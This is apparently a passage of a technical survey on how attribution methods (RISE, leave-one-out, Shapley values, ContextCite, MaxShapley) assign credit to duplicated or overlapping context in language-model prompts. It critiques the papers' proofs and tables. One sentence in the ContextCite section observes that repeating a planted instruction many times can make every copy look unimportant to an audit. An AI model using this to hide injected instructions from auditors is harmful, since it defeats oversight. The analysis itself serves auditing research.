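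Measuring redundancy separately can still be useful, because both a copy and an irrelevant passage can have a RISE score of zero. Halder and colleagues built an index that starts with the redundant information between a step in a model's reasoning and the earlier steps, then subtracts a multiple of the unique or synergistic information, whichever is larger. The index is positive for a step that repeats relevant material but not for an irrelevant step. On a set of annotated reasoning steps, its accuracy at identifying redundant steps was over 10 percentage points higher than that of methods based on text similarity or information gain. They estimated the index by converting the steps of many reasoning traces into numerical representations and sorting these into discrete categories, but an auditor who has to explain one answer to one prompt doesn't have a collection of traces.

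### Which contexts the formula averages over

A single prompt is also a problem for RISE, because mutual information describes variables that can take different values, and each unit in a fixed prompt has only one. A constant provides no information, so the formula taken literally gives every unit a raw contribution of zero. The formula needs a population of alternative contexts.

In their appendix, Sengupta and colleagues take the probabilities from "the data-generating process" together with the model, but they do not specify that process. When they discuss computation, they mention a sample of prompts or of generation steps. Sampling several generation steps from one prompt would not help, because the text of the prompt's passages stays the same as the model writes.

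Two correct applications of the RISE formula can give very different scores if they use different populations. If the population consists of hospital records in which note B always copies note A, each note determines the other and both contribute zero. An analyst could instead start with one record and make many versions of it, deleting each unit with a probability of one half. The variable is then whether a unit is present, and B's presence does not determine A's. Suppose the model avoids penicillin whenever it sees allergy note A or B, and reduces the dose whenever it sees C. B is absent from half the versions, and in those, whether the model avoids penicillin depends on A, so A contributes half a bit. B contributes half a bit for the same reason, and C contributes one bit, so the shares are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

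Statisticians can also make leave-one-out measure conditional information by retraining the model without the input being scored. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that, for optimal models trained with cross-entropy (the usual loss for language models), the resulting score is nonzero exactly when the input and the outcome are conditionally dependent. In that ideal case, leave-one-out and RISE would give zero to the same inputs. Deleting a passage from a prompt without retraining provides no such guarantee.

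Sengupta and colleagues also do not identify the estimator they used in their experiments, and they leave measuring its error to future work. They argue that preserving the main pattern of dependence matters more than getting precise values. This is reasonable for a rough ranking, but distinguishing a copy that should get zero from a passage that makes a small real contribution requires some precision. That precision would be difficult to get from a few dozen prompts when hundreds of numbers represent each unit.

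### Selecting which older units to keep

The RISE selector shortens a context before the model reads it, so its treatment of copies affects what the model reads. It always keeps a window of recent units, R, ranks each older unit by I(Cᵢ; T | R), and keeps the K highest-ranked. Sengupta and colleagues prove that an older unit scores zero if it adds nothing to the recent window. The selector will therefore skip an old note if the doctor's latest message repeats it.

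RISE also claims in Corollary 2 that the selector suppresses one of two older copies whenever the other is available. This does not follow, because the formula conditions only on R and the other copy is outside R. Suppose R contains the doctor's latest message. The older inputs are A and B, two allergy notes that repeat each other, and C, a passage about the patient's kidneys. There is room for two of these three, and A and B score 6 each while C scores 4. The selector keeps both allergy notes and drops C, and the model may then recommend a full dose to a patient who needs a reduced one.

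A sequential selector would avoid this:

1. Score every older unit by I(Cᵢ; T | R) and keep the best one. A and B tie, so suppose it keeps A.
2. Score the remaining units by I(Cᵢ; T | R, A). B now scores 0 and C scores 4.
3. Keep C, and continue in this way until no room is left.

The selected units are then worth 10 instead of 6, but the software has to score the remaining candidates again after every choice. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) develops this approach for prediction in general. One neural network predicts the outcome from the inputs chosen so far, and another estimates how much each remaining input would improve that prediction on average.

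Sequential selection can still miss passages that are useful only together. In the contract example, neither passage alone gives any information about the signer, so both score zero at the first step. *Efficient Approximate Solutions to Mutual Information Based Global Feature Selection* (2017) sets the better goal of finding the group of a given size whose members jointly provide the most information. Checking every group soon becomes impractical, since there are more than two million ways to choose 5 passages from 50.

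Sengupta and colleagues also prove that their selector finds the older units that matter, provided K is at least the number of such units. The proof assumes that the output is the sum of a part that depends on the recent window, a part that depends on a few important older units, and noise. It compares these important units with others that carry no relevant information. A copy of an important unit belongs to neither group, but it scores as highly as the original and can take another unit's place in the selection, as B did. The reported experiments test RISE's scores, not the selector.

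### How RISE performed in the experiments

Sengupta and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with questions from SQuAD, whose answers are short extracts from Wikipedia passages. They also tested OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, and reported similar behaviour. Both models are very small by current standards. The researchers created the redundancy artificially by repeating instructions, paraphrasing text, reordering units and adding overlapping passages.

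RISE compares scores only when the model's answer, or at least its most probable next token, stays the same, and it treats any change in those scores as instability in the explanation. But the inputs needed to produce an answer can change even when the answer doesn't. For example, if a model bases a prescription on note A, adding a note B that repeats the same information leaves the prescription unchanged but makes note A unnecessary.

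The main comparison used 20 examples. Rank stability is the Spearman correlation between unit rankings before and after a change to the prompt, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Top-5 overlap measures how many of the five highest-scoring units stay the same. Dup-Split measures how much credit fragments across copies, and lower values are better.

| Method | Rank stability | Top-5 overlap | Dup-Split |
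|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

RISE had a better Dup-Split value than perturbation, but attention had the best one. This contradicts the claim that RISE suppresses redundancy more strongly than both. RISE's value is also suspiciously uniform, at 0.50 with a reported spread of 0.00. If Dup-Split is the share of a pair's credit that goes to one copy, an even split in every example would produce this result. An even split would fit the formula, which treats exact copies identically, but not the claim that RISE prevents credit from splitting.

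Sengupta and colleagues present another table in the appendix as a breakdown of the main figures by type of change, but its results for RISE are very different.

| Change to the prompt | Rank stability | Top-5 overlap | Dup-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Paraphrase | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Reordering | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Main table | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last row lies outside the range of the other three, so it cannot be their average. A different sample of prompts or a different version of RISE might account for the gap, but Sengupta and colleagues don't explain it. The discrepancy affects their central claim, because RISE suppresses copies better than attention in the breakdown but worse in the main table.

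RISE's rank stability is low, at 0.31, but the paper argues that the other methods look stable only because attention spreads credit diffusely and the question dominates in perturbation. RISE is designed to move credit away from a unit when a copy appears, so its rankings ought to change. The running example partly supports this argument, since adding note B moves A from first place to joint last even when the calculation is exact.

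This defence covers only the changes that new copies cause. Reordering the same units creates no copies, so it gives RISE no such reason to move credit. Noise in the estimates would also lower the correlation, and scoring the same prompt several times from different samples would help separate the two causes, which a single figure cannot do. By contrast, a catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a test in which a large rank change counts against the attribution method, as a sign that it handles redundancy poorly. The tester removes the most important inputs, retrains the model and ranks the remaining inputs again. Whichever interpretation is right, an auditor should know that an accidental duplicate can reverse a RISE ranking without changing the answer.

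The other main test measured a removal gap on 30 examples. The researchers removed the two highest-scoring units and recorded the drop in the answer's log-probability, then did the same for the two lowest-scoring units and subtracted the second drop from the first. A positive gap means the high-scoring units mattered more. The researchers also measured how much credit split across overlapping passages.

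| Method | Removal gap (higher is better) | Split across overlapping passages (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | −3.15 ± 6.77 | 0.8445 ± 0.0914 |
| Leave-one-out | 3.79 ± 5.48 | 0.0139 ± 0.0749 |
| RISE | 3.79 ± 5.48 | 0.0139 ± 0.0749 |

RISE and leave-one-out have identical results, including the spreads. Identical rankings alone would produce the same removal gap, but the matching split values suggest that the scores were also the same or proportional. The most likely explanation is that the researchers computed RISE in this test from the same drops in log-probability as leave-one-out. The test therefore provides no evidence that RISE improves on leave-one-out.

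Both methods did clearly better than attention. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the average gap of 3.79 has a standard error of about 1, so a positive result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test favours methods of this kind, because the removal gap measures almost the same thing as leave-one-out. How an analyst removes text can also affect the outcome. *ICE* (2026), which evaluated explanations of seven language models, found that results differed by 8 to 44 percentage points between deleting text and replacing it.

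Tests based on removal can also leave out the cases where repetition matters most. Yuan and colleagues examined a benchmark whose developers masked each part of a page, filtered out ambiguous cases, and kept the part whose removal made the answer least probable. Among 145 questions, this procedure kept 68% of the questions whose evidence had no copy on the page, but only 37% of the questions whose evidence had one. A method could therefore do well on the remaining questions and still handle copies badly.

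In the example where perturbation gives the question 0.92 of the credit, RISE-Lite gives it about 0 and divides the credit among the system instructions (0.27) and three context passages (0.21, 0.39 and 0.12). Sengupta and colleagues explain that the model needs the question to generate an answer but can recover the question's information from the rest of the prompt. This is hard to believe, because the same passage can answer many questions, so someone who saw only the passage and the instructions could rarely predict the answer. The question should therefore usually get a high score under RISE's own definition.

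There are at least two other ways to get a score near zero. If the analyst used the same question throughout the sample, the question was a constant and could carry no mutual information, however much the answer depended on it. Alternatively, RISE-Lite may have calculated something other than the defined quantity. The removal test adds to the doubt, because if the question had counted as a unit there, leave-one-out would have ranked it first and RISE-Lite would have ranked it last, and the two methods could hardly have produced the same gap. Either the tests used different units or they used different versions of RISE. The 0.92 also overstates how much the methods disagree about the evidence. Without the question, perturbation gives all the remaining credit to the second passage, which RISE-Lite also scores highest.

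Sengupta and colleagues link to an anonymised repository of data and code, which other researchers could use to identify the estimator and resolve the conflict between the tables. No independent replication appears to exist. The closest outside evidence concerns leave-one-out, whose results RISE matched exactly. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether attribution scores can show whether a model took a claim from retrieved passages or from memory. It measured this by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random claim of one kind above a random claim of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and leave-one-out reached only 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, probably because copies and model memory can make up for a removed passage.

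## Dividing credit among repeated inputs with Shapley values and ContextCite

Leave-one-out and RISE both give each of the two allergy notes in the running example a score of zero, because each note makes the other unnecessary. On the credit-sharing view, this is a mistake. The allergy information raised the answer's log-probability by 6, and the notes should share the credit for that increase. Removing either note has the same effect, so each should get 3.

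This argument assumes that copies that play the same role should receive equal credit, and that all the credits should add up to the whole effect of the context. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley described a rule for dividing credit that satisfies both principles.

### The Shapley value

Shapley studied cooperative games, in which players produce some value together and have to divide it. Here the players are context units, and v(S) is the gain in the answer's log-probability when the context contains only the units in the set S. A unit's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over every order in which the units could be added. The running example has six such orders.

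| Order | Gain when A arrives | Gain when B arrives | Gain when C arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Whichever allergy note comes first adds 6, and the other adds nothing. Each note comes first in half of the orders, so each averages 3. Passage C always adds 4, and the scores add up to 10.

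The general formula groups together all the orders in which the same units arrive before unit i:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of units that excludes i, |S| is the number of units in S, and d is the number of units in the context. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S precede i. For note A, the empty set has a weight of 1/3 and {C} has a weight of 1/6. A adds 6 to each of these sets and nothing to a set that contains B, so its score is 6/3 + 6/6 = 3.

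This is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full context.
- Symmetry: two units get the same score if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a unit that never changes the value gets zero.
- Additivity: if the value is the sum of two parts, each unit's score is the sum of its scores for the parts.

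Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shapley Context Pruning* that any reasonable ranking of context should satisfy all four axioms. Symmetry gives duplicated passages equal credit, and the null-player axiom gives irrelevant passages no credit. Additivity lets an analyst score correctness and faithfulness to the sources separately, then add the results. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, so any other rule violates at least one. Leave-one-out violates efficiency, because its scores of 0, 0 and 4 add up to 4 rather than 10. A rule that gave all 6 points to whichever note came first in the prompt would violate symmetry.

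Sharing credit also provides the stability that Sengupta and colleagues wanted from RISE. Adding note B leaves passage C at 4 and the allergy's combined score at 6, so their shares stay at 0.4 and 0.6. These shares stay the same for any number of exact copies.

### What equal shares can hide

If the context contains n copies of the allergy note, only the first one added has any effect. Each copy is equally likely to be first, so each gets 6/n. Passage C still gets 4, so it outranks every allergy note once there are two copies. With ten copies, each note gets 0.6. An auditor who reads only the highest-scoring passage will then learn about the patient's kidneys and miss the allergy, even though the allergy had the larger effect.

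A cutoff can make this worse. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* counts a document as relevant to an answer if its share of the positive scores exceeds 1.5 times an even share. With six documents, the cutoff is 0.25. Suppose the six are the allergy note, the kidney passage and four irrelevant documents. The note's share is 0.6 and the passage's is 0.4, so both pass. If copies of the allergy note replace two of the irrelevant documents, the three notes each have a share of 0.2, and the rule would count only the kidney passage as relevant.

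Adding the scores of all the copies recovers the full 6, but the auditor first has to know which units are copies.

Two passages can also get equal scores whether the model needs both or either one is enough. In the earlier contract example, the model can identify the signer only when it has both passages. Each gets half of the one bit of information about the signer, which avoids the double counting that occurred under RISE. But two copies of a single passage that named the signer would also get half a bit each.

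| The two passages | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out score of each |
|---|---|---|
| State the same fact | 0.5 | 0 |
| Establish a fact only together | 0.5 | 1 |

Reporting both scores distinguishes the two cases. Another option is the Harsanyi dividend, which Chen and colleagues suggest for finding sentences that connect other pieces of evidence. For two units it is v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B), the value they produce together minus the sum of what each produces alone. It is −1 for the copies and +1 for the combination. In the running example, the dividend for the two allergy notes is −6. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the units in it, so note A gets 6 for what it contributes alone and −3 for its overlap with B.

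### A test with duplicated sentences

Chen and colleagues compared leave-one-out with Shapley values on a question about a painkiller's current standard dose and who issued it. They wrote ten sentences, including two that state the new dose of 8 mg and two that name the medical officer who issued it.

| Sentences | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Two that state the new dose | 0 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
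| Two that name the officer | 0 and −0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| One that withdraws the old dose | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| One that states the old dose | −1 | −0.8 |
| Four on unrelated matters | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |

Leave-one-out gave the sentences that answer the question about the same scores as the unrelated ones. The Shapley values separated them clearly, but the highest score still went to the sentence withdrawing the old dose, which states neither the new dose nor the officer's name. That sentence appears only once, while each answer appears twice. Adding the scores of the two dose sentences gives 1.5 and puts them first. However, the groups overlap, because one of the sentences naming the officer also mentions the 8 mg dose.

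Chen and colleagues constructed this single example to show the problem. The scores are based on estimates from a network of about 3 million parameters, not on a language model's probabilities. They trained the network to estimate the value of a set of sentences, using examples in which people had marked the supporting evidence. The example illustrates how the two rules treat redundant sentences, but it is not evidence of how a particular language model used them.

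On ordinary benchmarks, the same network performed almost identically under both rules. The probability of ranking a supporting sentence above an irrelevant one was 0.784 with Shapley values and 0.779 with leave-one-out on HotpotQA, and 0.773 with both on MS MARCO, a collection of search questions. The similarity is expected for HotpotQA, which uses Wikipedia text, where Cho and Lee found little repetition. Leave-one-out was also faster, so the case for sharing credit depends on contexts in which copies are common.

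Part of the difficulty is that Shapley values are expensive to compute. An exact calculation needs the value of every subset of the context, which means 1,024 subsets for ten units and more than a million for twenty. Analysts usually sample random orders instead. Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sampling error for all n units is at most

B √( 2 ln(2n/δ) / M )

where B is the largest value a context can have and M is the number of sampled orders. They used 50 orders by default. For ten sentences and 95% confidence, the formula then guarantees only that the error is below about half of B. Reducing the guaranteed error to 5% of B would take about 4,800 orders. Typical errors are likely to be much smaller than this worst case, but they still matter. In a test that hid five relevant sentences in a longer text, the Shapley method recovered all five 65.5% of the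 time with 50 orders, compared with 68.5% for exact leave-one-out. It needed 500 orders to catch up.

### How ContextCite works

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, also tests many subsets of the context, but it fits a simple formula to the results instead of averaging over orders:

1. Give the model the question and the full context, and record its answer R.
2. Create an altered context by keeping each unit with probability one half and deleting the rest. Repeat this, for example, 32 times.
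3. For each altered context, compute the probability p that the model assigns to R, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which units were present.
5. Use each unit's weight in the formula as its score.

The formula has the form

predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if unit i was present and 0 if it was not. The conversion to log-odds helps because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, whereas a linear formula can produce any number. When an answer is improbable, its log-odds and log-probability are almost equal. In the running example they differ by about 0.5 for the full context, so the calculations below use log-probability for simplicity.

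ContextCite chooses the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets many small weights to exactly zero, which suits contexts in which only a few units matter and reduces the number of altered contexts needed. In one example, 32 altered contexts were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

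Cohen-Wang and colleagues support the assumption that few units matter by counting relevant sentences. For 95% of the statements they examined, at most 11 sentences were relevant in a news summarisation task and at most 6 in a Wikipedia question-answering task. But they counted a sentence as relevant only if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Two copies of an essential fact may therefore both go uncounted, so this evidence is least informative about contexts with repeated content.

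### Why ContextCite can lose credit for copies

The effect of copies is easiest to see without the penalty and with a very large number of altered contexts. Because the method decides independently whether to keep each unit, a unit's weight then equals the answer's average log-probability when the unit is present minus the average when it is absent.

Suppose there are n copies of the allergy note. Adding one copy raises the log-probability by 6 if all the others are missing, and by nothing otherwise. Each of the other n − 1 copies is missing half the time, so they are all missing with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The weight of each copy is therefore

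6 / 2ⁿ⁻¹

With three copies, each gets 1.5, and together they receive only 4.5 of the original 6. Passage C keeps its weight of 4.

| Copies of the allergy note | Shapley, each | Shapley, together | Linear fit, each | Linear fit, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Unlike with Shapley values, adding up the copies' weights therefore does not restore the missing credit. The penalty can make this worse by reducing the small weights to zero. Someone who repeats a planted instruction many times could make every copy look unimportant.

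A linear formula cannot represent the fact that either note alone is enough. With two copies, the allergy raises the log-probability by 0 when the context contains no notes, by 6 when it contains one, and by 6 when it contains both. The best linear fit predicts 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5.

Using too few altered contexts creates another problem. If a fact appears ten times, only about one altered context in a thousand will lack every copy, so a set of 32 has a 3% chance of including one. Otherwise, every context in the set contains the fact, and the results provide no evidence that the answer depends on it.

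Kernel SHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values, fits a similar linear formula but gives more weight to contexts with almost everything or almost nothing removed. With enough altered contexts, the formula's coefficients converge on the Shapley values, so ten copies would still share the full 6. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's equal weighting identified more influential sentences on ordinary documents, especially with few altered contexts, so the choice between the methods depends partly on how repetitive the context is.

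Cohen-Wang and colleagues recognised that the linear formula might fail when many units contain the same information. They suggest setting aside some altered contexts and checking how well the scores predict the results for them. One measure of this is the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results. In the running example, the weights 3, 3 and 4 give a correlation of about 0.86 across all eight possible contexts, compared with 0.57 for the leave-one-out scores. The check can reveal a badly fitting formula, but a good result does not rule out diluted credit, since the weights 3, 3 and 4 still rank the kidneys above both allergy notes.

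The original 2024 evaluation tested ContextCite with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the smaller Phi-3-mini on Wikipedia questions, questions that required several documents, and news summaries. With 32 altered contexts, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity at finding sentences whose removal made the answer less probable. Attention came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. The evaluation did not separate facts that appeared once from those that were repeated.

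### Sharing credit without rerunning the model

*MaxShapley* avoids altered contexts altogether. It is designed for search engines that write answers from web pages and might one day pay the publishers. A language model first breaks the answer into key points, then scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is

U(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ × (highest support for point j from any source in S)

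where wⱼ is the importance of point j. A second source adds nothing to a point unless it supports the point better than the first.

This makes exact Shapley values easy to calculate. Suppose note A fully supports the allergy point, with a score of 1, and a vaguer copy B has a score of 0.5. Both notes cover the first half of the support, so each gets 0.25. Only A covers the other half, so it gets another 0.5. If the point is worth 6, A receives 4.5 and B receives 1.5. Two equally good copies would receive 3 each.

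After scoring the support, the software only has to sort the sources for each point, which takes very little computation. On MuSiQue, a set of questions requiring two to four reasoning steps, the highest-scoring sources closely matched those that people had marked as relevant, with an overlap of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method used 5.4% of the tokens that a full Shapley calculation needed. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as *MaxShapley* to achieve a similar result. This was a demanding comparison because Nematov and colleagues, in a 2025 study that the paper cites, had found Kernel SHAP more accurate and efficient than other Shapley-based methods for attributing answers to retrieved sources.

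The method agreed less closely with full Shapley values on the ranking of sources. Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the scale used, it was strong for HotpotQA and MuSiQue (at least 0.49) and moderate for MS MARCO (at least 0.26). The full calculation is an imperfect standard, because a language model grades a new answer for each subset of sources. In one case, the grader gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers with the same meaning.

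Because *MaxShapley* is a corroborative method, it does not establish what influenced the model. This may be acceptable when the goal is to pay publishers, but an auditor investigating a wrong prescription needs evidence of how the model used its input.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) applies a similar idea to groups of language-model agents that pass messages to one another. A language model uses the record of a completed run to trace each part of the final output back to the messages it came from. The method then identifies which sets of agents were sufficient to produce each part and divides the credit using a version of the Shapley value.

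If two agents independently supply the same fact and either is sufficient, the formula gives each half the credit. In one example of a restatement, agent B supplies evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E writes the answer from B's original message. The analysis might list both {B, E} and {B, C, E} as sufficient, but the method drops the larger set because C adds nothing to it. B and E then share the credit and C gets none. A copy's origin can therefore affect its score, but not when the only evidence is the effect of removing units.

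In a medical question-answering system with three agents, this approach needed 85.7% fewer language model calls than a full Shapley calculation, as expected when analysing one run instead of all seven nonempty groups of agents. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.814. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two methods agree exactly under certain conditions, including that the order of the agents' messages makes no difference and that the record shows everything relevant. The result also depends on the language model tracing the messages correctly. They do not claim that there is a single correct way to trace them, but they report that different analysing models led to similar scores.

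### What should replace a missing input

All these calculations need a value for a context with some inputs missing. With text, an analyst can delete a passage. Many other models, such as those that score loan applications, require every field to be filled, so the analyst has to choose substitutes for the missing inputs. Researchers disagree about how to do this when the inputs are correlated, and copies are the extreme case of correlation.

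Independent filling draws the missing value from the whole population, while conditional filling draws it only from cases that match the remaining inputs. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are allergic to penicillin, and two fields, A and B, always record the same allergy status. A model reads only field A and avoids penicillin if that field records an allergy. The table gives the probability that it avoids penicillin for an allergic patient, depending on which fields the analyst keeps.

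| Filling method | Neither field | A only | B only | Both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With independent filling, keeping B does not help, because the model reads whatever value the analyst draws for A. With conditional filling, B's value determines A's, so B gets half the credit even though the model never reads it.

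The argument for independent filling is that it describes the model. Changing field B would not change the recommendation, so an explanation of the model should give B no credit. But independent filling also creates impossible records, in which field A lists no allergy and field B lists one. A model may respond to such a contradiction as it never would to a real record, and the scores will partly reflect that response.

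Conditional filling keeps the records realistic and measures how informative each field is about the recommendation, which is useful for studying the data. But it would give the same scores to a model that avoids penicillin if either field records an allergy. This is a serious weakness for an audit of the model's behaviour, because the scores cannot be used to tell which fields a model uses.

Deleting text avoids having to invent a replacement, but it gives both allergy notes equal credit even if the model always prefers A. Replacing A with a note that contradicts B could reveal the preference, but the record would be unrealistic.

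*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* estimates Shapley values for retrieved documents by giving the model different subsets of them. It omits a step of Kernel SHAP that assumes the documents are independent, since retrieved documents often overlap. To reduce estimation error, it pairs each subset with the documents left out of it and averages several fits. However, even exact Shapley values would divide the credit equally between two interchangeable copies.

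### Earning more credit by repeating a source

Sharing credit among copies gives people a reason to repeat themselves. Suppose two publishers each provide one copy of a fact worth 6 units of credit, so each gets 3. If the first publisher posts the fact twice, each of the three copies gets 2, so the first publisher gets 4 and the second gets 2, although neither has supplied anything new. If the first publisher posts it nine times, the split is 5.4 to 0.6.

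One reply is that repetition cannot increase the copies' total credit, which is 6 however many there are. This limits the inflation that worries Sengupta and colleagues, but it doesn't help the second publisher, whose share shrinks.

An analyst can also treat publishers, instead of pages, as the players. Each publisher then gets 3 no matter how many copies it posts. This works when the analyst can tell who owns each page. A publisher that posts under several names could still collect several shares.

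*MaxShapley* discusses the opposite concern, that a second source deserves extra credit if it independently confirms the first. It proposes multiplying a fact's value by 1 + λ(t − 1) when t sources support it, where λ is between 0 and 1. A higher λ gives more credit for confirmation, and a cap can limit the total. The proposal gives the two publishers the following scores.

| Rule | Each posts once | First publisher posts twice |
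|---|---|---|
| No bonus (λ = 0) | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| Bonus with λ = 0.5 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 8 and 4 |
| Same bonus, multiplier capped at 1.5 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 6 and 3 |
| Full credit for every source (λ = 1) | 6 and 6 | 12 and 6 |

The bonus makes copying more profitable, and the cap only partly offsets this. *MaxShapley* therefore recommends removing duplicates or grouping related sources before rewarding confirmation, because syndicated articles and light rewrites can look like independent support. Exact duplicates are easy to remove. However, a rewrite of a laboratory's report may look as similar to the original as a second laboratory's report of the same result, and only the second laboratory's report is independent confirmation. Telling them apart requires knowing where each one came from.

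## Treating all copies of a fact as one unit

An analyst who knows which units are copies of a fact can measure the fact's effect directly by removing all the copies together and recording how far the answer's log-probability falls. The fact-level view scores a fact this way instead of adding up the copies' Shapley values.

In the running example, removing both allergy notes reduces the gain from 10 to 4, so the allergy fact scores 6. Removing passage C reduces the gain from 10 to 6, so the kidney fact scores 4. The two scores add up to the whole gain. They would be the same with ten allergy notes, because the analyst would remove all ten together. Scoring each fact takes only one extra run of the model.

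The method works best when each unit holds a single fact. Suppose C is missing and note B mentions both the allergy and the weak kidneys. Removing A and B to test the allergy also removes the mention of the kidneys, so the log-probability falls by 10. Removing B to test the kidneys lowers it by 4. The scores add up to 14, more than the drop of 10 from removing both notes, because the kidneys are counted twice. Covering only the words about the allergy in each note would avoid this double counting.

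Yuan and colleagues therefore start from facts rather than passages. They define a fact unit as a single fact needed to derive the answer, so looking up a number involves one fact unit and computing a ratio involves two. The equivalent evidence set of a fact contains the places a benchmark lists as evidence for it, plus every strict copy.

Grouping copies does not prevent double counting when an answer combines different facts. If the answer is a ratio, removing every copy of either number may make the answer wrong, so each number gets credit for the whole ratio.

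### Group scores in RISE

Sengupta and colleagues extend RISE to groups in an appendix. For a group g, with C₋g for all the units outside it, the raw contribution is

Δ_g = I(C_g; T | C₋g)

The chain rule splits this into what each member adds to the members before it. For the two allergy notes,

I(A, B; T | C) = I(A; T | C) + I(B; T | C, A)

If we again use drops in log-probability as a proxy for information, the allergy group's score is 6 + 0 = 6. The group score therefore restores the credit that exact copies lose under RISE. Dividing each group score by the total gives 0.6 for the allergy and 0.4 for the kidneys, the same shares as before note B was added.

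Sengupta and colleagues state that a group never scores less than any of its members, but in the proof they write that this is not true in general. The difficulty comes from placing the member first in the chain. Its term is then I(Cᵢ; T | C₋g), which ignores the rest of the group, whereas the member's own RISE contribution takes the rest of the group as known. Placing the member last solves the problem:

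Δ_g = I(rest of g; T | C₋g) + I(Cᵢ; T | C₋g, rest of g)

The units outside the group and the rest of the group together make up every unit except Cᵢ, so the last term is Δᵢ. The other term cannot be negative, so a group's score is always at least as high as any member's.

Sengupta and colleagues add the condition that the rest of the group provides nothing new once the member is known, and conclude that the group and the member then have equal scores. Copies meet this condition but contradict the conclusion, since the allergy notes score 6 as a group and 0 separately.

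The table compares the score of each pair of passages considered earlier, treated as a group, with the sum of the two passages' individual scores. All scores are in bits.

| The two passages | Group score | Sum of separate scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the same fact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Establish a fact only together | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| State two separate facts | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The group score distinguishes the last two rows, which separate RISE scores could not do. In partial information decomposition, the difference equals the redundant information minus the synergistic information. A difference of zero is ambiguous because a pair could contain equal amounts of both.

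RISE's group formula also requires each unit to belong to only one group. A hospital letter that states two facts would have to go into the group for one fact or the other, unless the analyst first splits it.

### Two sufficient causes

Leave-one-out resembles the but-for test that courts use for causation. Under this test, as described in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. The test fails when two causes are each sufficient, which philosophers call overdetermination. Either allergy note is enough by itself to produce the recommendation, so by this test neither note caused it.

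The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that handles such cases. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some permitted change to the circumstances. Note A qualifies because the recommendation depends on A once B is gone. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number, the degree of responsibility:

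degree = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on the cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters must switch before one vote is decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

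In the running example, the outcome is a drug other than penicillin at a reduced dose. Removing C alone changes the dose, so C has a degree of 1. Removing A changes the outcome only after B is gone, so A has a degree of 1/2, and by symmetry so does B. If the analyst treats A and B as one unit, the allergy has a degree of 1.

Halpern's 2015 revision of the definition comes even closer to the fact-level view. It lets the analyst hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. With B held in place, removing A makes no difference, so A is not a cause by itself. The allergy information is lost only when both A and B are removed, so the pair is the cause and each note is part of a cause.

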